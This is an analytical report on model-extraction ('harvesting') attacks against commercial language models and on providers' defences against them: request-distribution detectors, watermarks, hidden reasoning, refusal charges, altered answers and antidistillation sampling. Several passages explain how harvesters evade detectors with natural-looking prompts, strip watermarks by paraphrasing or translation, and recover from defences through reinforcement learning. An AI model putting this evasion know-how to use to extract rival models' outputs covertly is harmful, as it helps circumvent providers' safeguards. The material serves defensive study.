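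### One detector, two results

Academic researchers have tried to detect harvesting from the requests alone. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of requests with ordinary past traffic. An embedding model first turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings have similar lists. The detector then calculates a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how different two batches are:

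$$\text{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

Here $\bar{k}(X,Y)$ is the average similarity between a request in batch $X$ and one in batch $Y$, and $\bar{k}(X,X)$ is the average similarity between different requests within $X$. If the average is 0.6 both within and between the batches, the result is 0. If the average between the batches falls to 0.4 while the averages within them stay at 0.6, the result is 0.4.

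To set the alarm threshold, the researchers compared 1,000 pairs of honest batches and chose a level that only 5% of the pairs exceeded, so the method needs no examples of harvesting. They tested it on 14 combinations of attacker and normal traffic, in batches of 1,500 requests. It flagged every batch that consisted entirely of harvesting requests and 0.3% of the honest batches. The lowest false positive rate among six older methods they adapted for comparison was 7.3%.

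Later in 2026 Shuze Liu, who led that study, and another group tested the same detector again. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared ten defences against several ways of harvesting. In one method, called SeqKD, the harvester takes prompts from a fixed pool and trains on the answers. In another, QEDKS, it starts from three questions and generates hundreds more from templates and follow-ups. The results for the MMD detector were very different:

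| Study | Requests per batch | Traffic | Harvesting batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Guo and Dong | 1,500 | All harvesting | 100% | 0.3% |
| Liu, Guo and Dong | 1,500 | 10% harvesting | 93.7% | 0.3% |
| Liu, Guo and Dong | 1,500 | 5% harvesting | 59.0% | 0.3% |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | 50 | All harvesting, generated questions | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | 50 | All harvesting, fixed pool | 0% | 0 of 4 |

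The fixed pool was hard to detect because it looked like normal use. Real people's chatbot conversations supplied 80% of the prompts, and public question sets in subjects such as mathematics and science supplied the rest. Two older detectors, PRADA and SEAT, each flagged only 5% of these batches. The smaller batches may explain part of the difference between the studies, since 50 requests provide much less information than 1,500. But Liu, Zhao and colleagues are probably right that the detectors respond mainly to how the questions were written.

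MMD and SEAT could flag an honest benchmarker and miss a harvester that uses natural prompts. A benchmark that applies one template to hundreds of specialised problems looks more like the generated questions, which both detectors flagged every time, than like the fixed pool. Avoiding detection doesn't necessarily make the harvester's model much worse, either. The student trained on the fixed pool scored slightly higher than the one trained on generated questions with one pair of models (61.1% against 59.1%), but lower with another (57.6% against 63.3%).

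The false positive rates also offer limited reassurance. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had only four honest batches left for testing, and a detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still pass four in a row about 6% of the time. Liu, Guo and Dong had far more, but they took most of their normal requests from standard datasets, such as film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, and compared each batch with earlier requests from the same kind of source. A commercial provider would compare a mathematics benchmark with a mixture of programming, homework, emails and other requests, so the benchmark would stand out.

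The accounts in Anthropic's first three cases sent about 670 requests each on average, so most would never fill a batch of 1,500. A provider would have to combine accounts, and if it did so at random, harvesting would probably make up much less than 5% of the batch. It would therefore need to link suspicious accounts by payment or timing before this detector could help.

Neither study reproduced harvesting on a commercial scale. In the second, the accuracy of the fixed-pool students hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 requests, which suggests that they learned little from most of the data. Providers also have evidence that the researchers lacked, including payment records and internet addresses. The studies are good evidence that the content of requests is not enough by itself to detect harvesting, but they don't measure how well a provider can detect it with all its information.

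### Names and familiar phrases

A finished model may contain clues about its training. The best-known clue is output that identifies the model as a rival's product. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. A model trained on thousands of ChatGPT's answers could easily learn to do this, since some of those answers would include ChatGPT's name.

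A model trained on harvested ChatGPT answers could call itself ChatGPT, but so could a model whose developer only collected web pages. DeepSeek said that the OpenAI answers in its training data came from web pages it had collected. Suppose that 60% of models trained on harvested ChatGPT answers sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and so do 30% of models trained on ordinary web text. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the name only doubles the odds of harvesting. The absence of a rival's name is even weaker evidence, because a developer can remove it from the training data with a simple text search.

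A chatbot may also call itself Claude because its owner forwards questions to Claude, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did. An investigator who tests such a service through its chat page would be examining Claude and would learn nothing about the company's own model. Testing downloaded weights avoids this problem.

Similar phrasing has even more innocent explanations. *Asking Back* (2026), a study of hidden marks in model behaviour, distinguishes deliberate watermarks from "fingerprints", the stylistic habits a model has anyway. It argues that only watermarks allow a proper calculation of how likely a match is to occur by chance. Nobody knows how often an unrelated model would develop a particular fingerprint on its own or pick it up from the web.

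The same is true of reasoning that follows a familiar pattern. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) notes that public datasets contain tens of thousands to millions of reasoning traces from advanced models. A developer can download such a dataset without querying the original model, and may be allowed to use it if the traces come from a model such as DeepSeek-R1, whose licence permits distillation.

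DuFFin is an attempt to measure resemblance more systematically. It counts how often a suspected model gives the same answers to multiple-choice questions as its alleged teacher. Liu, Zhao and colleagues applied it to three student models trained on the outputs of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and to four models that were not. A useful test would give the students higher scores. When each student was paired with each of the other four models, the student scored higher in only 2 of the 12 pairs, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

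Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the four comparison models, agreed with the supposed teacher on 70.5% of the questions, while the best student agreed on 46.7%. The comparison model belongs to the same family as the teacher, so its developer probably trained both in similar ways. Capable models also agree when they both answer correctly. A shared mistake would be stronger evidence of harvesting, particularly if few other models make it, but even that could come from a web page that both developers used.

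### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a pattern that a provider deliberately puts into its outputs, as Genius did when it hid a Morse-code message in the apostrophes of its lyrics. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a quarter of the vocabulary at every step. When several tokens would do, the teacher model picks from that quarter slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text may learn the same pattern.

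To test a suspected student, the provider counts how many of its predicted tokens fall in the secret quarter. For an unrelated model, the share should be about 25%. If $G$ out of $T$ predictions do, the provider calculates

$$z = \frac{G - 0.25\,T}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times T}}$$

Of 10,000 predictions, about 2,500 would fall in the secret quarter by chance, with a standard deviation of about 43. If 2,700 do, $z$ is 4.6. Chance alone would produce a count at least that high about twice in a million tests.

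Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, found that distillation removed the watermarks that existing methods put into neural networks. The watermarks were unrelated to the model's main task, so a student model could learn the task without them. A text watermark is harder to avoid because it is in the answers that the student copies.

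*TextSeal* (2026) tested this with reasoning traces. The teacher model generated 5,000 traces with each of three watermarks, including Google's SynthID. The researchers kept only traces that passed a quality filter, removed problems the student could already solve, and trained students on what remained. All three watermarks left a clear signal in the students.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues had much less success with three other methods and 1,000 requests. One found almost no signal in any student. Another, called Radioactivity, produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if the student had not learned the watermark. The watermark made practically no difference to this value, which was 0.32 for a student that copied watermarked answers to the fixed pool and 0.36 for one that copied unmarked answers.

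The radioactivity test also produced a serious false alarm. A student trained on unmarked answers to the generated questions had a p-value of about 1 in 38 million, almost the same as its counterpart trained on watermarked answers. A provider relying on the test would have been nearly certain, wrongly, that the first student was trained on its watermarked text. Repetition is one possible cause, because the calculation assumes that predictions are independent. *TextSeal* reduces this problem by counting each repeated combination of context and prediction only once. Providers should still try a test on models they know were not trained on their watermarked text before accusing anyone.

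The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because *TextSeal* used different watermarks and more texts, which were probably also longer. Its result may not carry over to commercial harvesting, though, because the students learned from full reasoning traces and most customers now receive only summaries. Its test also requires access to the student's predictions, which is easy to get when a company publishes its weights, as most of the accused Chinese developers do, but harder with a closed model.

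A harvester can try to remove a watermark by rewriting the answers before training. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, tried paraphrasing and a filter that deleted three tokens on each side of every equals sign. They concluded that any rewriting strong enough to hide their watermark also ruined the reasoning that made the text worth copying. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that translating answers into French and back before training lowered the student model's accuracy from about 58% to 49%, while a lighter paraphrase lowered it by only two points. They could not show that either method removed a watermark, because students trained on the original answers had no clear watermark signal to remove.

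Other designs might survive better. In July 2026, Lv, Zhou and colleagues gave a conference presentation on ReasMark, a watermark designed to identify a teacher's reasoning after distillation. The comparison of ten defences did not include it. *Asking Back* proposes marking behaviour instead of word choice. The provider gives the teacher hidden instructions that produce a recognisable habit, which students then learn. In one family of models, the student showed the habit more reliably than the teacher.

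Even a perfect watermark would show only that a developer trained on the provider's text, not whether it harvested that text or picked it up by accident. A provider could reduce this problem by using a different secret key for each customer, which could connect a finished model to a particular account. But that customer might have published its transcripts, and someone else might have trained on them. Researchers have also begun to study the risk that someone could forge a watermark to incriminate a competitor.

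### Release dates

Investigators also compare the timing of a suspected campaign with model release dates, as Anthropic did with MiniMax. A match helps identify the company, but ordinary testing before a release could also explain it.

When a model gains a skill soon after a rival first demonstrated it, the timing is similarly ambiguous. The developer may have copied the skill, or both companies may have used the same published research. Several providers now release models every few months, so almost any model comes out shortly after one of its rivals.

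Release dates are more useful for rejecting an accusation of distillation than for proving one. Distillation is unlikely if the student model was released only a few days after the teacher, but a gap of several months is consistent with both copying and independent work. Release dates already cast doubt on parts of the American agencies' list of distilled models.

### Separating a benchmarker from a harvester

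A customer's requests over weeks or months may distinguish benchmarking from harvesting better than a single request, which seldom shows the difference. A benchmarker has to give each new model the same tasks, or the scores won't be comparable. Testing ten models on 500 tasks, four times each, takes 20,000 requests but only 500 different tasks. A harvester gains more from new tasks, so its 20,000 requests might include many thousands of them. It could repeat old tasks to look like a benchmarker, but it would pay for answers that add little to its model's training. The number of different tasks is far from a perfect signal, because benchmarkers replace old tasks and a coding agent may turn one task into a hundred different requests. But a provider could measure it from traffic alone, and none of the three detectors in the second study uses it.

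Links between accounts can appear within hours, and they distinguish harvesters fairly well from benchmarkers who test under their own names. They are a poor guide to whether a company that the provider refuses to serve is harvesting or benchmarking, because such a company has to hide its identity to do either.

Direct evidence of training normally comes last, perhaps months later, because the provider has to wait for the finished model. The best evidence it could hope to find there would be a tested watermark with a separate key for each customer. Direct evidence can come earlier if the developer also uses the provider's model to write or monitor its training software, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

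A watermark is also the only one of these methods that might expose a company that ran an honest benchmark and later trained on the transcripts, because the benchmark traffic would have shown no sign of harvesting. It is uncertain whether a watermark would work for a benchmark of 2,000 transcripts, since signals survived training in the experiment that began with 5,000 traces, but not reliably in the one with 1,000 answers.

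## Limiting what outputs can teach

A provider that can't reliably tell harvesters from benchmarkers can still make its outputs less useful as training data. It can withhold the model's reasoning, make that reasoning harder to extract, or alter answers so that a model trained on them performs poorly. These controls all affect honest customers too, and some protect less well than they appeared to in early tests.

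### Hidden reasoning

Hiding the reasoning trace removes the richest training data, and both Anthropic and OpenAI found that student models learned less from summaries than from full traces. Google's Gemini models supplied the traces for *s1*, but Google soon stopped showing their reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Interconnects also notes that prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini, so the change took a source of data away from academics as well as harvesters.

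Anthropic, like OpenAI, still charges customers for hidden reasoning at the same rate as visible output. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning add 80 cents to a request. If a coding agent goes wrong an hour into a task, the developer has at most a summary of its reasoning to help work out why. A benchmarker can still score the final answers, but has less evidence of whether the model solved a problem or remembered the solution from its training data.

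Some providers have also restricted or withdrawn API features that help harvesters. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Many providers have restricted access to token probabilities, and Anthropic stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's reply, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both features had honest uses. Developers wrote the opening words to make a model answer in a particular format. Some academic benchmarks score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, so they can't run in that form on a model that doesn't return probabilities.

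### Reasoning that works in only one conversation

A model working on a long task needs access to its earlier reasoning. Claude's API sends that reasoning to the customer in "thinking blocks", which are encrypted so the customer can't read them. The customer's software stores the blocks and returns them with each new message.

Anthropic now restricts where these blocks work through a feature it calls "preserved thinking". In its help article *Preserved thinking*, the company acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier parts of a conversation, but says that harvesters commonly did so too. When a developer sends a block back, the API checks that the developer's instructions, the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote the reasoning. If anything has changed, it returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let the request continue without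 that reasoning.

Anthropic also limits which models and accounts can use a block. For example, the developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1. Reasoning from four recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. A harvester that loses an account therefore can't continue its saved conversations from a new account with the reasoning intact. The restriction also makes a leaked transcript less likely to expose personal information in the reasoning.

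Anthropic first checked for edited conversations only on accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. For Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, it applied the check to everyone.

Anthropic has acknowledged that the check breaks some ordinary software. Many developers shorten a long conversation by replacing its older messages with a summary, which counts as an edit. Anthropic offers its own tool for this, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use it. They can also avoid the error by dropping the reasoning, but Claude may then use significantly more output tokens, presumably because it has to redo that reasoning. To delete a password from a conversation's history, a developer must also delete every reasoning block after it.

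The check also complicates some experiments. To test whether an agent halfway through a task would behave differently under another instruction, an evaluator might copy the conversation, change the original instruction and let both versions continue. But the changed copy either fails or continues without its earlier reasoning, so the two versions differ in more than the instruction. Anthropic lets developers add instructions or tools later in a conversation, which is enough for some of these tests. A team that continues another team's transcripts from its own account also loses the reasoning. The API reports which blocks it has dropped, so a careful evaluator can allow for the change.

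### Paying for blocked requests

In September, Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests, even when Claude has written nothing. Anthropic's *Release notes* list three categories of refusal that incur the charge, including refusals of attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

Charging makes blocking more effective. If every attempt costs $c$ and a share $s$ of attempts succeed, a harvester pays on average

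$$\frac{c}{s}$$

for each trace it obtains. At 5 cents per attempt, a trace costs 10 cents if half the attempts succeed and $25 if one in 500 does. When blocked attempts are free, the harvester pays only for its successes, so a trace costs 5 cents however rarely it succeeds.

Even so, 1,000 traces at $25 each would cost $25,000, which a company that trains large models can easily afford. The bigger obstacle is probably that the harvester would need about 500,000 attempts, which gives the provider many chances to notice the pattern, impose stricter limits and close accounts.

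Honest developers can trigger the same safeguard by accident. Anthropic's examples of requests it may block include asking for the model's private notes or for a running log of its reasoning. Such wording may be in an old tool description. A company that wants the log only to audit an agent's decisions, with no plan to train a model, may still have its requests blocked. It can still ask the agent to briefly justify a result, point to its evidence or list the steps it took.

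A single wrong block costs the evaluator little. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so a blocked coding request of 100,000 tokens would cost 80 cents. Two wrong blocks in a benchmark of 2,000 such requests would cost $1.60, but if the benchmark's standard instructions caused the classifier to block every request, the evaluator would lose $1,600 and get no score.

Anthropic tells developers to reword a blocked prompt, and to contact support if that fails. Rewording works for a product, but an evaluator who rewords the prompt for one model can no longer compare that model's score fairly with the others' scores.

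Anthropic has also tried to narrow its penalties. Since 20 October, a company that resells access to Claude, or builds a service on it, can label each request with the end customer it came from. Anthropic can then restrict one harvester without cutting off the service's other users.

### Rewritten, wrong and shortened answers

Providers can't hide everything useful to a student model, because customers need answers, but they can change the answers to make them worse training material. Anthropic announced in February that it was working on safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. Libon and colleagues describe one such safeguard, which was revealed when source code for Claude Code leaked. The API silently added descriptions of invented tools to Claude Code sessions, presumably to contaminate any training data that a harvester made from them.

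*DistillGuard* tested nine versions of such defences, with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, as the teacher and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. In three versions, another model rewrote every answer, more freely in each version than in the last. In three more, the teacher gave plausible but deliberately wrong answers to 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts. One version removed the working and left only the final answer, and the other two cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

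The study measures protection by comparing a student trained on defended answers with one trained on normal answers. It measures the cost to customers by comparing the teacher's own scores with and without the defence:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{\text{student's score, defended}}{\text{student's score, undefended}} \qquad \text{DC} = 1 - \frac{\text{teacher's score, defended}}{\text{teacher's score, undefended}}$$

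An ideal defence would make both numbers low. Nine defences were tested on three benchmarks, and only one of the 27 DE results showed substantial protection. Removing the working reduced the student's score on the MATH-500 competition problems from 67.8% to 31.4%, a DE of 0.46. It did not reduce the student's programming score, probably because a finished program contains most of the reasoning a student needs.

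The other 26 results lay between 0.93 and 1.03. Students trained on the most freely rewritten answers solved eight more of the 500 mathematics problems than students trained on normal ones, a difference probably due to chance. When 30% of the training answers were wrong, the student's rating on a conversation test fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%, a difference of four problems.

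Deliberately giving wrong answers harms the provider's customers more than it harms the student model. If 30% of answers are wrong, customers lose 30% of the correct answers they would otherwise have received, a DC of 0.3. The student lost 7% of its score on one test and almost nothing on the others.

These results may understate what a defence can do, because the student was already a capable model. DE does not compare the student with its own performance before training. If the teacher had little to teach it, every defence would have a DE near 1. The one success may also be partly misleading, since training on bare answers could have stopped the student from working step by step, as it did before. A harvester that noticed the drop in performance would discard the data and go back to the original model, so the defence would have prevented an improvement without making the rival's product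 worse.

On the other hand, a more careful harvester than the naive one in the study would probably do better against the same defences.

### Antidistillation sampling

*DistillGuard* did not test defences that change how the teacher selects each token. The best-known is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. It makes the teacher more likely to select tokens that should harm a student trained on them.

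The provider can't see the harvester's student, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy student, as a stand-in. It measures the proxy's loss $\ell$ on tasks it wants to protect, such as mathematics problems, and calculates the gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta_P)$. This is the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights $\theta_P$ would increase the loss fastest.

Next, the provider needs a harm score for each token $v$ that the teacher might write. If the proxy trained on $v$, its weights would move in the direction that makes $v$ more likely. The score measures how far this movement agrees with the harmful direction:

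$$\Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta_P) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln p_{\theta_P}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. A positive score means that learning to write $v$ at this point should make the proxy worse at the protected tasks.

Calculating a separate gradient for every possible token would take far too long. The provider instead makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. It can then estimate all the scores by comparing the two copies' predictions:

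$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\ln p_{\theta_P + \epsilon \nabla \ell}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p_{\theta_P}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\epsilon}$$

A token gets a high score if the damaged copy is more likely to write it than the healthy copy is.

Finally, the teacher picks its next token with probability

$$q(v) \propto p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\tau} \, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's usual probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher writes normally.

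Suppose the teacher normally chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and harm scores of 0, 5 and 10. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 54%, 25% and 21%. The most harmful token is now twice as likely, but the teacher still picks the first token more than half the time. A token that was almost impossible before stays very rare.

The formula has a built-in limit on how far the teacher can drift. If $p$ is the teacher's normal distribution at the chosen temperature, $q$ is the distribution that maximises

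$$\sum_v q(v)\,\Delta(v) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The second term subtracts a penalty for departing from $p$, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the penalty heavier. But a slight change in probabilities can still put a wrong digit into a calculation, so the provider also has to test how many correct answers it loses at each value of $\lambda$.

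Libon and colleagues concentrated on strengths of the defence at which the teacher still answered at least 70% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In that range, when the teacher's accuracy fell by 20%, the student's fell by about 40%. This is a much better trade-off than deliberately wrong answers gave in *DistillGuard*, but few customers would accept a model that had become 20% less accurate.

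The method also needs extra computing. In this experiment the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the proxy had 3 billion, so running two copies of the proxy took almost as much computing as running the teacher. The overhead would be much smaller for a large commercial model if a small proxy still worked.

### Which harvester the test assumes

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether such a defence works without first specifying the harvester, which they do with three quantities. The query budget $Q$ is the number of requests the harvester can make, the data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts it has, and the interface profile $P$ describes what it can send and see through the API.

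Most earlier tests assumed that the harvester submits each prompt only once, so the number of requests $Q$ equals the number of prompts $D$. But good prompts are expensive to produce, while another answer to the same prompt costs only the API fee, so a real harvester may send many more requests than it has prompts. A defence that spoils one answer per prompt may fail if the harvester collects several.

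The ETH Zurich group tested this with antidistillation sampling on 5,231 school mathematics problems. They varied the number of requests and one feature of the interface, and both affected how well the defence appeared to work. Even the weakest harvester, which received one answer per prompt, recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy by processing the collected text in simple ways. Earlier tests had not accounted for such processing, even though a provider can't prevent it.

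The group did not search for the strongest attack, so the defence may be even weaker than these results suggest. A provider that strictly limits requests might reasonably rely on it, even if another provider could not. But a headline such as "cuts a student's accuracy by 40%" is weak evidence of protection by itself. Libon and colleagues worry that lawyers and policymakers will treat deployed defences as real protection, and that this false confidence could do more harm than no defence at all.

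### After reinforcement learning

Most tests of these defences also stopped when the student had finished learning from the teacher, but a commercial developer would normally continue with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this further training.

They first compared the two kinds of training on mathematics. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone produced a better model than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone. A serious harvester therefore has good reason to do both.

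They then used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and each student had 0.5 billion. Immediately after distillation, the students trained on altered answers performed worse than one trained on normal answers. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up. They also outperformed a model that had received only reinforcement learning, so even the altered answers had helped. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher too inaccurate for customers to want.

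A student can recover because reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to build on. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In an invented example, a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts without distillation, 5% after distillation from the altered teacher and 10% after distillation from the normal one. With 16 attempts, the chances of at least one success are 8%, 56% and 81%. The defence halves the student's accuracy, but the student still finds correct solutions to learn from far more often than a model that never saw the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues measured the same tendency in experiments where distillation especially increased the share of problems a model could solve when given many attempts.

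They report a similar result for summaries, which most providers use instead of altered answers. After reinforcement learning, student models gained about as much from material derived from summaries and final answers as from full traces. The researchers conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. They informed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which approved publication.

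The evidence is strongest for small models and mathematics. The researchers lacked the computing power to combine both kinds of training in models with more than 3 billion parameters. In OpenAI's experiment with much stronger students, full traces still gave an 8-to-10-point advantage after a light round of reinforcement learning. More training might have closed that gap, or full traces may matter more for long security tasks than for school mathematics. OpenAI also trained its student directly on the summaries, so its test was not quite the same.

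A defence could still make a harvester use more compute even if the final scores are equal, since a damaged student model may need more reinforcement learning to catch up. That matters to a developer that is short of chips.

### What the providers' figures count

Providers report much better results. Anthropic says its new methods leave harvesters with around 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

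Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower. This figure excludes finished answers, grades and tasks, all of which can train a model.

Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't notice. Suppose harvesters used to take 100 million reasoning tokens a week, and now take 5 million in ways Anthropic recognises and 10 million in a way it doesn't. Anthropic would report a fall of 95%, although the real fall was 85%. The company describes its evidence as early.

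OpenAI's figure is the share of attempts that succeed, so how much a harvester obtains also depends on how many attempts it makes. Collecting 1,000 traces would take about 1,850 attempts at the old rate and 500,000 at the new one. That is a large improvement against the kinds of attempt OpenAI counted, but a new kind might succeed more often.

A student model doesn't lose ability in proportion to the data it loses, so neither company's figure measures how good a rival's finished model will be. In *s1*, a student trained on 1,000 examples solved one fewer competition problem out of 30 than a student trained on the full 59,000, despite having 98% less data. The researchers had chosen those 1,000 examples carefully, whereas a harvester can't choose which 1% of its attempts will succeed. But a harvester that starts with far more data can lose most of it and still have enough. One per cent of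 the 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu allegedly harvested Claude's reasoning would be about 7,700, over seven times as many examples as *s1* used.

A harvester can also make up for missing data with another provider's model or its own reinforcement learning. To measure what the controls achieve, a provider could train three copies of the same student model: one on the outputs a harvester could obtain before the controls, one on those it can obtain now, and one on no rival's outputs. If all three then received the same reinforcement learning, the performance gap between the second and third would show how much a harvester can still gain from the provider's outputs. OpenAI's experiment comes closest to this, but both of its students learned from the teacher.

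### Wrong scores for honest evaluators

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that providers "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Providers could hardly do this to every user. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss of accuracy would be too much for a commercial model. Providers would therefore need a detector to choose whose responses to alter, and detectors tend to confuse benchmarkers with harvesters. If a detector flagged 900 harvesters and 800 honest benchmarkers, altering their responses would spoil almost as many benchmark tests as harvesting attempts.

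If a model's true score is $a$, and the provider makes a random share $r$ of its answers wrong, the evaluator will on average record

$$a(1-r)$$

For a model that really solves 60% of the tasks, the rates of wrong answers tested in *DistillGuard* would have these effects:

| Share of answers altered | Recorded score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| 5% | 57% | 3 |
| 15% | 51% | 9 |
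| 30% | 42% | 18 |

An error of three points can put the best model behind its competitors. The evaluator would have little reason to suspect anything, because the altered answers would look like the ordinary mistakes that good models also make. Repeating the test would reduce the random error, making the evaluator more confident in the incorrect score of 57%.

The evaluator could run the same test from a second account that the provider knows and trusts. If each account attempted 500 tasks four times, with the same variation between attempts as in the earlier benchmark example, the difference between the two accounts' scores would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The evaluator would usually detect a three-point error this way, but not a one-point error. But the agencies list such quality checks among harvesters' tactics, so an honest evaluator who runs them may look more suspicious.

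An altered answer could hide a danger in a safety test. An evaluator measuring whether a model can help with cyberattacks would record too low a score, and might tell a government that the model is less capable than it is. If the provider has the model write a convincing wrong answer, as *DistillGuard* did, an evaluator testing for honesty might instead conclude that the model is deceptive or deliberately underperforming, when the provider's defence caused the behaviour.

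It would help if providers could alter answers in ways that harm student models trained on them but leave benchmark scores unchanged. Paraphrasing leaves scores nearly unchanged, but it gave almost no protection in *DistillGuard*. Removing the working did protect mathematics, and an evaluator who needs only the final answers could still score them. But an answer without working would be useless to a mathematician who has asked for a proof, an example Javaheri and colleagues use to show why the same omission harms both researchers and harvesters.

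Open refusals are much better for evaluators than secret alterations, because evaluators can see which answers are missing and account for them. But providers have a reason to prefer secrecy. A refusal alerts a harvester, which can then adjust, while unnoticed alterations waste its money and may spoil its model. Providers could limit the harm to honest testers by telling affected customers some months later that their answers had been altered. By then a harvester might already have trained on the data, but an evaluator could still withdraw the score.

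## How harvesting became a core security threat

For years, copying a model through its API was mainly a research topic and a breach of contract. By late 2026, AI companies' threat intelligence teams were investigating it alongside espionage and extortion. The NSA, CISA and FBI, which more often warn companies about hackers and spies, have recommended altering the answers sent to suspected harvesters.

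A company that treats something as a core threat names it and assigns a team to it. The team monitors for it, follows a procedure when it finds a case, tries to identify who is responsible, and shares what it learns with other companies and the public. Anthropic now does nearly all of this for output harvesting. OpenAI does most of it, and Google has published less.

### Earlier entries in the security catalogues

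Security specialists had listed model extraction as an attack well before the 2026 accusations, though they disagreed about what kind of attack it was. ATLAS, the American nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies it as exfiltration, meaning an attacker takes something valuable out of a system. ATLAS also lists training a substitute model as preparation for other attacks, because someone with a copy can search it for inputs that fool the original.

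NIST, the US standards agency, published a taxonomy of attacks in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The taxonomy classifies model extraction as an attack on privacy, along with methods for recovering training data from a model.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, gave "model theft" its own entry in its 2023 top ten for language-model applications. The entry covered both stealing a model's weights and copying the model through queries. OWASP dropped the entry from the 2025 edition, published in November 2024, and moved copying through an API into a broader entry called "unbounded consumption", which also covers floods of requests that slow a service down or run up its owner's bill.

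The demotion made sense for OWASP's readers, most of whom build products on rented models and have none of their own that could be copied. But two months before DeepSeek released R1, a leading guide for practitioners still treated copying as one form of overuse. All three organisations were mainly concerned with harm to the model's owner or users. Developers later argued that a copy could also endanger everyone else.

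### What the companies have set up

Google's threat intelligence group published a report on 12 February 2026 that used the terms "model extraction" and "distillation attacks". It described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. Google called such copying intellectual property theft and blamed unnamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google acknowledged that these attacks do not usually endanger ordinary users, because they leave the service's confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. Information security traditionally protects those three properties, so Google was in effect describing a business risk.

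Anthropic's September threat report lists harvesting as one of seven "harm areas", along with cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological weapons, and conventional weapons. The company's Threat Intelligence team gives Moonshot a code, GTG-16002, as it does every group it tracks, including a suspected Russian espionage group (GTG-20006) and a set of extortionists (GTG-50014).

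| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, February report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Illicit distillation | Adversarial distillation | Model extraction, distillation attacks |
| Team | Threat Intelligence | None named in its September report | Threat intelligence group |
| Monitoring | Classifiers, account metadata | Classifiers, network monitoring | Detected one campaign in real time |
| Response | Links accounts to a company, then bans them | Bans networks, fixes flaws, tightens sign-up | Protected Gemini's hidden reasoning |
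| Attribution | Seven Chinese companies | Part of one campaign, to Moonshot | No names |
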